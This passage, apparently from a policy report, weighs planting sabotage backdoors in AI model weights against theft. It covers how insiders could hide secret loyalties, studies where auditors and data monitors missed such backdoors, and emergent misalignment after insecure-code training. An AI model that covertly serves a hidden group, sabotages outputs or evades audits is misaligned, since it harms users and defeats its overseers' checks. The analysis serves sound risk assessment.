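A supporter of traps could reply that customers never need to run the altered weights. The developer could store only an altered file and restore the clean weights when a trusted server loads it. If W is the clean weights and D is the change that adds the backdoor:

stored file = W + D

running model = stored file − D

The difference D can be fairly small. One common fine-tuning method represents the change to a 10,000 by 10,000 grid of weights with two strips of 10,000 by 16 numbers. That is 320,000 numbers for 100 million weights, or 0.32%. At that ratio, D would be about 6.4 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model. The server would have to keep D secret and subtract it exactly.

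This would protect customers from misfires, but if a server skipped the subtraction, they would get the sabotaged model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend regularly comparing the models in service with a reference hash, a short number calculated from the approved weights, and requiring more than one person to authorise each deployment. A developer with two versions of every model would depend heavily on both measures.

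The bigger problem is that this arrangement catches few thieves. The weights in an inference server's memory have to be clean, so someone who steals them gets no backdoor, and those copies are the hardest to protect. The stored file should be encrypted anyway, so its backdoor matters only if the thief has the decryption key but not D. A thief who has both versions can compare them and see exactly what the developer changed. The fake weight files that Anthropic plans to use as bait could catch some of the same intruders without putting a backdoor in the real model.

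### A hiding place for an insider's backdoor

A secret loyalty makes a model covertly serve a particular person or group. In the most advanced form that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the model would look for ways to help that person or group in any situation, without a trigger. They think current models cannot do this but later ones may be able to.

Executives are a particular concern. A chief executive can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access, and may also influence the internal review. Junior researchers have less authority but work directly with the training data and weights. A colleague who finds hidden behaviour knows that something is wrong if the company forbids all of it, but if the company approves some backdoors, the colleague has to ask whether this is one of them and may not be allowed to know the answer.

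An approved programme would also give an insider an excuse for suspicious work, such as training a model to behave differently for certain users and keeping the reason from colleagues. Testing the finished model is unlikely to expose the insider. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning their models, which favoured a particular politician. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name detected the loyalty in 0% of attempts, even when they knew what activated it. Knowing the name raised the best result to 17%. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it.

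Monitoring the training data worked better. Another AI model that rated how concerning each training conversation was could pick out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it made more mistakes than when they made up a larger share. But a secret backdoor programme would need an exemption from this monitoring, or would have to tell the monitors what to ignore. Monitoring also has limits. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a model checking the data missed the harmful examples even when told exactly how the attack worked.

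The best safeguard would be a sealed register of approved backdoors, which the developer would deposit with an outsider before training. Investigators would treat any other hidden behaviour as an attack, so an insider couldn't plant a backdoor and later claim it had been approved. The register wouldn't prove that the training data planted only the backdoors it described, and thieves would have a reason to steal it.

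### What sabotage training might do to the rest of the model

A model that learns to do one harmful thing may start doing others. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the security holes. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code didn't do this, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose.

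The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. GPT-4o's was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. On the eight questions, it gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. This experiment is the closest to a sabotage backdoor, and it suggests that most of the damage would appear only when the trigger is present.

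The boundary isn't always this clear. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested ways of preventing the effect in *Conditional misalignment*, including adding harmless conversations to the training data. The models then seemed well behaved until a prompt resembled the harmful part of their training. For models trained on mixtures that included insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer in a simple code template.

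| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | With a cue resembling the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | Near zero | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row is relevant to a developer that hopes to avoid the problem by teaching its model that sabotaging thieves is legitimate. An acceptable reason reduced the problem, but prompts that mentioned a class and legitimate purposes still led to misaligned answers. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect (0.3%).

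Some researchers think the danger is easy to avoid. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both of their runs. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, they could have avoided it by stopping training earlier, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task. But apart from an unfinished version of one of them, the two models that became misaligned in both runs were the only ones with more than 200 billion weights, and frontier models are probably even larger.

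Model size matters less with other kinds of training. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model with only 7 billion weights gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27 to 35% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so making sabotage subtle might not reduce this risk.

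Not all of this evidence shows that a model has turned malicious. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, trained a model on unusual but harmless tastes and still found misaligned answers about 5% of the time. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model acquires an evil personality in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that answers were worse on questions that the original model internally processed more like the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 tests. Rewriting advice data as code, or code data as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average.

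If Li and colleagues are right, a sabotage backdoor would probably affect work like the thief's more than it affects everyday conversation. That would add to the misfire problem, because honest users doing similar work would be the most exposed. Once the backdoor activated, a stolen copy might also behave in ways its developer never planned, so a model trained to spoil calculations could give a bystander dangerous advice. But no experiment has trained a frontier model to sabotage only thieves, and the developer would mix in far more examples of good behaviour than these studies used. The results justify testing for wider damage, but they don't show it is inevitable.

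### What suspicion costs a seller

The 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip shows how suspicion of an unproven backdoor can hurt a company. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking features.

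Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Its security chief argued that building them in would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20, according to press reports. In August Nvidia said it could sell between $2 billion and $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to October if political problems eased. It sold about $50 million worth:

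$50 million ÷ $2 billion = 2.5% of the lower figure

The backdoor allegation can't explain all of that loss, because Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. In September it reportedly told them to stop buying a different Nvidia chip. Officials may have used the security accusation to justify a decision they already wanted to make. Still, a developer that had announced hidden sabotage in its models couldn't deny the charge, as Nvidia could, and could only promise customers that the sabotage was meant for someone else.

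Customers would have good reason to want more than a promise. A bank that uses a model to write software can't tell from the code whether an odd mistake is an accident. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a backdoored coding model that is in service for nine months before anyone notices the backdoor. Every system updated in that time becomes suspect, and companies and governments have to rewrite years of work. Their scenario concerns a Chinese attack, but customers would face much the same clean-up if someone obtained the owner's trigger.

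Allied governments would ask whether the developer or the US government might use a backdoor against them. They would have reason to, given the Crypto AG case, in which the CIA and German intelligence weakened encryption machines. Some would probably choose an open-weight model they could run and study themselves, even if it was less capable.

A company that planted a backdoor would have to decide whether to tell its auditors. If it told them, more people would know the secret. If it didn't, the audit would be misleading, and an auditor who found the backdoor might reasonably report that someone had compromised the model. Banerjee and Aarne argue that national security work requires examining a model's internals, because questioning the model is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. The customers most worried about sabotage would therefore be the most likely to look for the planted one.

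### Who would be liable

No court appears to have ruled on a trap in model weights, but older cases about traps suggest that the owner could be liable for injuries. In *Katko v. Briney*, an Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who entered a bedroom in their empty farmhouse. It badly injured a man who had broken in to steal old bottles and jars. In 1971 the state's supreme court upheld a $30,000 award to him, ruling that owners could not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone just to protect property. A backdoor that corrupts medical or weapons calculations is much more like the shotgun than one that makes a stolen model write slow code, because it could cause serious injury or death.

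American law also makes it a crime to damage computers intentionally by sending them harmful code without authorisation, and it covers many computers abroad. The developer could argue that it sent nothing, since the thief took the code. A prosecutor could reply that the developer had planted the code for a thief to take. The law has no general exception for victims who retaliate, and bills introduced in 2017 and 2019 to create a limited one never passed. It does exempt lawfully authorised intelligence work, so the developer would face less legal risk if a government agency directed the backdoor. But a rival could then more easily treat the sabotage as an act of the American state.

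Legitimate users harmed by a backdoor would have the simplest legal claim. A revised European directive, which treats software as a product and covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, lets people claim for some kinds of harm caused by a defective product without proving that its maker was negligent. A developer would find it hard to argue that a model was working properly when a planted backdoor made it give a legitimate user wrong answers. In most countries, a company that sold such a model without disclosing the backdoor might also face claims that it had deceived its customers.

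### Accidents and escalation

A state that steals a capable model may use it in power grids, hospitals or military command systems. If a backdoor then activates, it may hurt people who had no part in the theft, such as patients in a hospital that loses power. This risk remains even if, as a supporter of backdoors could fairly argue, the thief is to blame for relying on stolen software.

Sabotage can also spread beyond its target. In 2017 Russian military hackers distributed destructive software, later called NotPetya, through a Ukrainian accounting program. The software reached companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and an American official estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. A language model's weights don't copy themselves from machine to machine as NotPetya did, but a thief can sell them or pass them to an ally, and faulty code that the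 model writes can end up in products used all over the world.

Once the weights are stolen, the developer can't switch the backdoor off. That makes the threat more credible, but it is dangerous in a crisis. A date or phrase that seemed harmless when the developer chose it could activate the backdoor while two nuclear powers are close to war, without either government ordering it.

A rival might interpret a failure caused by a backdoor as the start of an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An officer who knew that an American company had sabotaged some of a warning system's software might find it harder to stay calm when the screens went blank, since attackers often try to blind their opponent first.

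Even a bluff about backdoors can contribute to a crisis, although it can't misfire on a customer. If a developer announces that its models contain traps, any serious failure in a system that runs a stolen copy could look deliberate, even if an ordinary bug caused it. Banerjee and Aarne note that the fear of diplomatic damage and retaliation restrains states from sabotaging foreign companies. A private developer that planted backdoors against foreign armies would take a similar risk on behalf of a whole country, without any authority to do so.

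The developer could limit the damage by making the model refuse or give obviously useless answers instead of wrong ones. The developer could also exclude medicine, infrastructure and nuclear systems from the sabotage. But a thief mainly fears hidden mistakes in important work, so either limit would weaken the deterrent.

### Ranking the changes by risk

The table ranks four changes from least to most risky. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has compared all four in the same model.

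| Change to the model | Capture | Misfire | Cover for an insider | Loss of trust | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Low | Very low | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Refusal by disposition | Low | Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate |
| Lock | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Sabotage backdoor | High | High | High | High | High |

Fingerprints come first because their hidden behaviour is harmless. Someone who learned the secret prompts could make the model give a few strange answers, or block the prompts on a stolen copy, but could not use them to hurt a customer. An insider might still disguise a harmful backdoor as a fingerprint. A reviewer who can see the training examples could check for this fairly easily, because the answers in a real fingerprint have no harmful purpose.

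Refusal by disposition, in which the model openly stops helping a thief, comes second. It has no secret trigger to steal, and an auditor can compare the model's behaviour with what its developer has published. But false evidence of theft could interrupt an honest company's service. A refusal could also be dangerous if the model was controlling something important, though the operators would know that it had stopped and could switch to another system.

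Locks rank a close third because the owner's service depends on the key. A stolen key gives the thief a working model, and a lost key or faulty chip could shut out honest customers. The hardened lock for image classifiers also made the model much less accurate for its rightful owner, a problem that fingerprints and refusals have so far avoided. For critical systems, however, locks may be safer than refusals, because a locked copy works badly from the first day and a thief is unlikely to use it to run a power station.

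Sabotage backdoors are by far the riskiest of the four. An enemy who steals the trigger can use it to harm customers, and a misfire can harm them too. In either case, the victims may not notice until the damage has spread.
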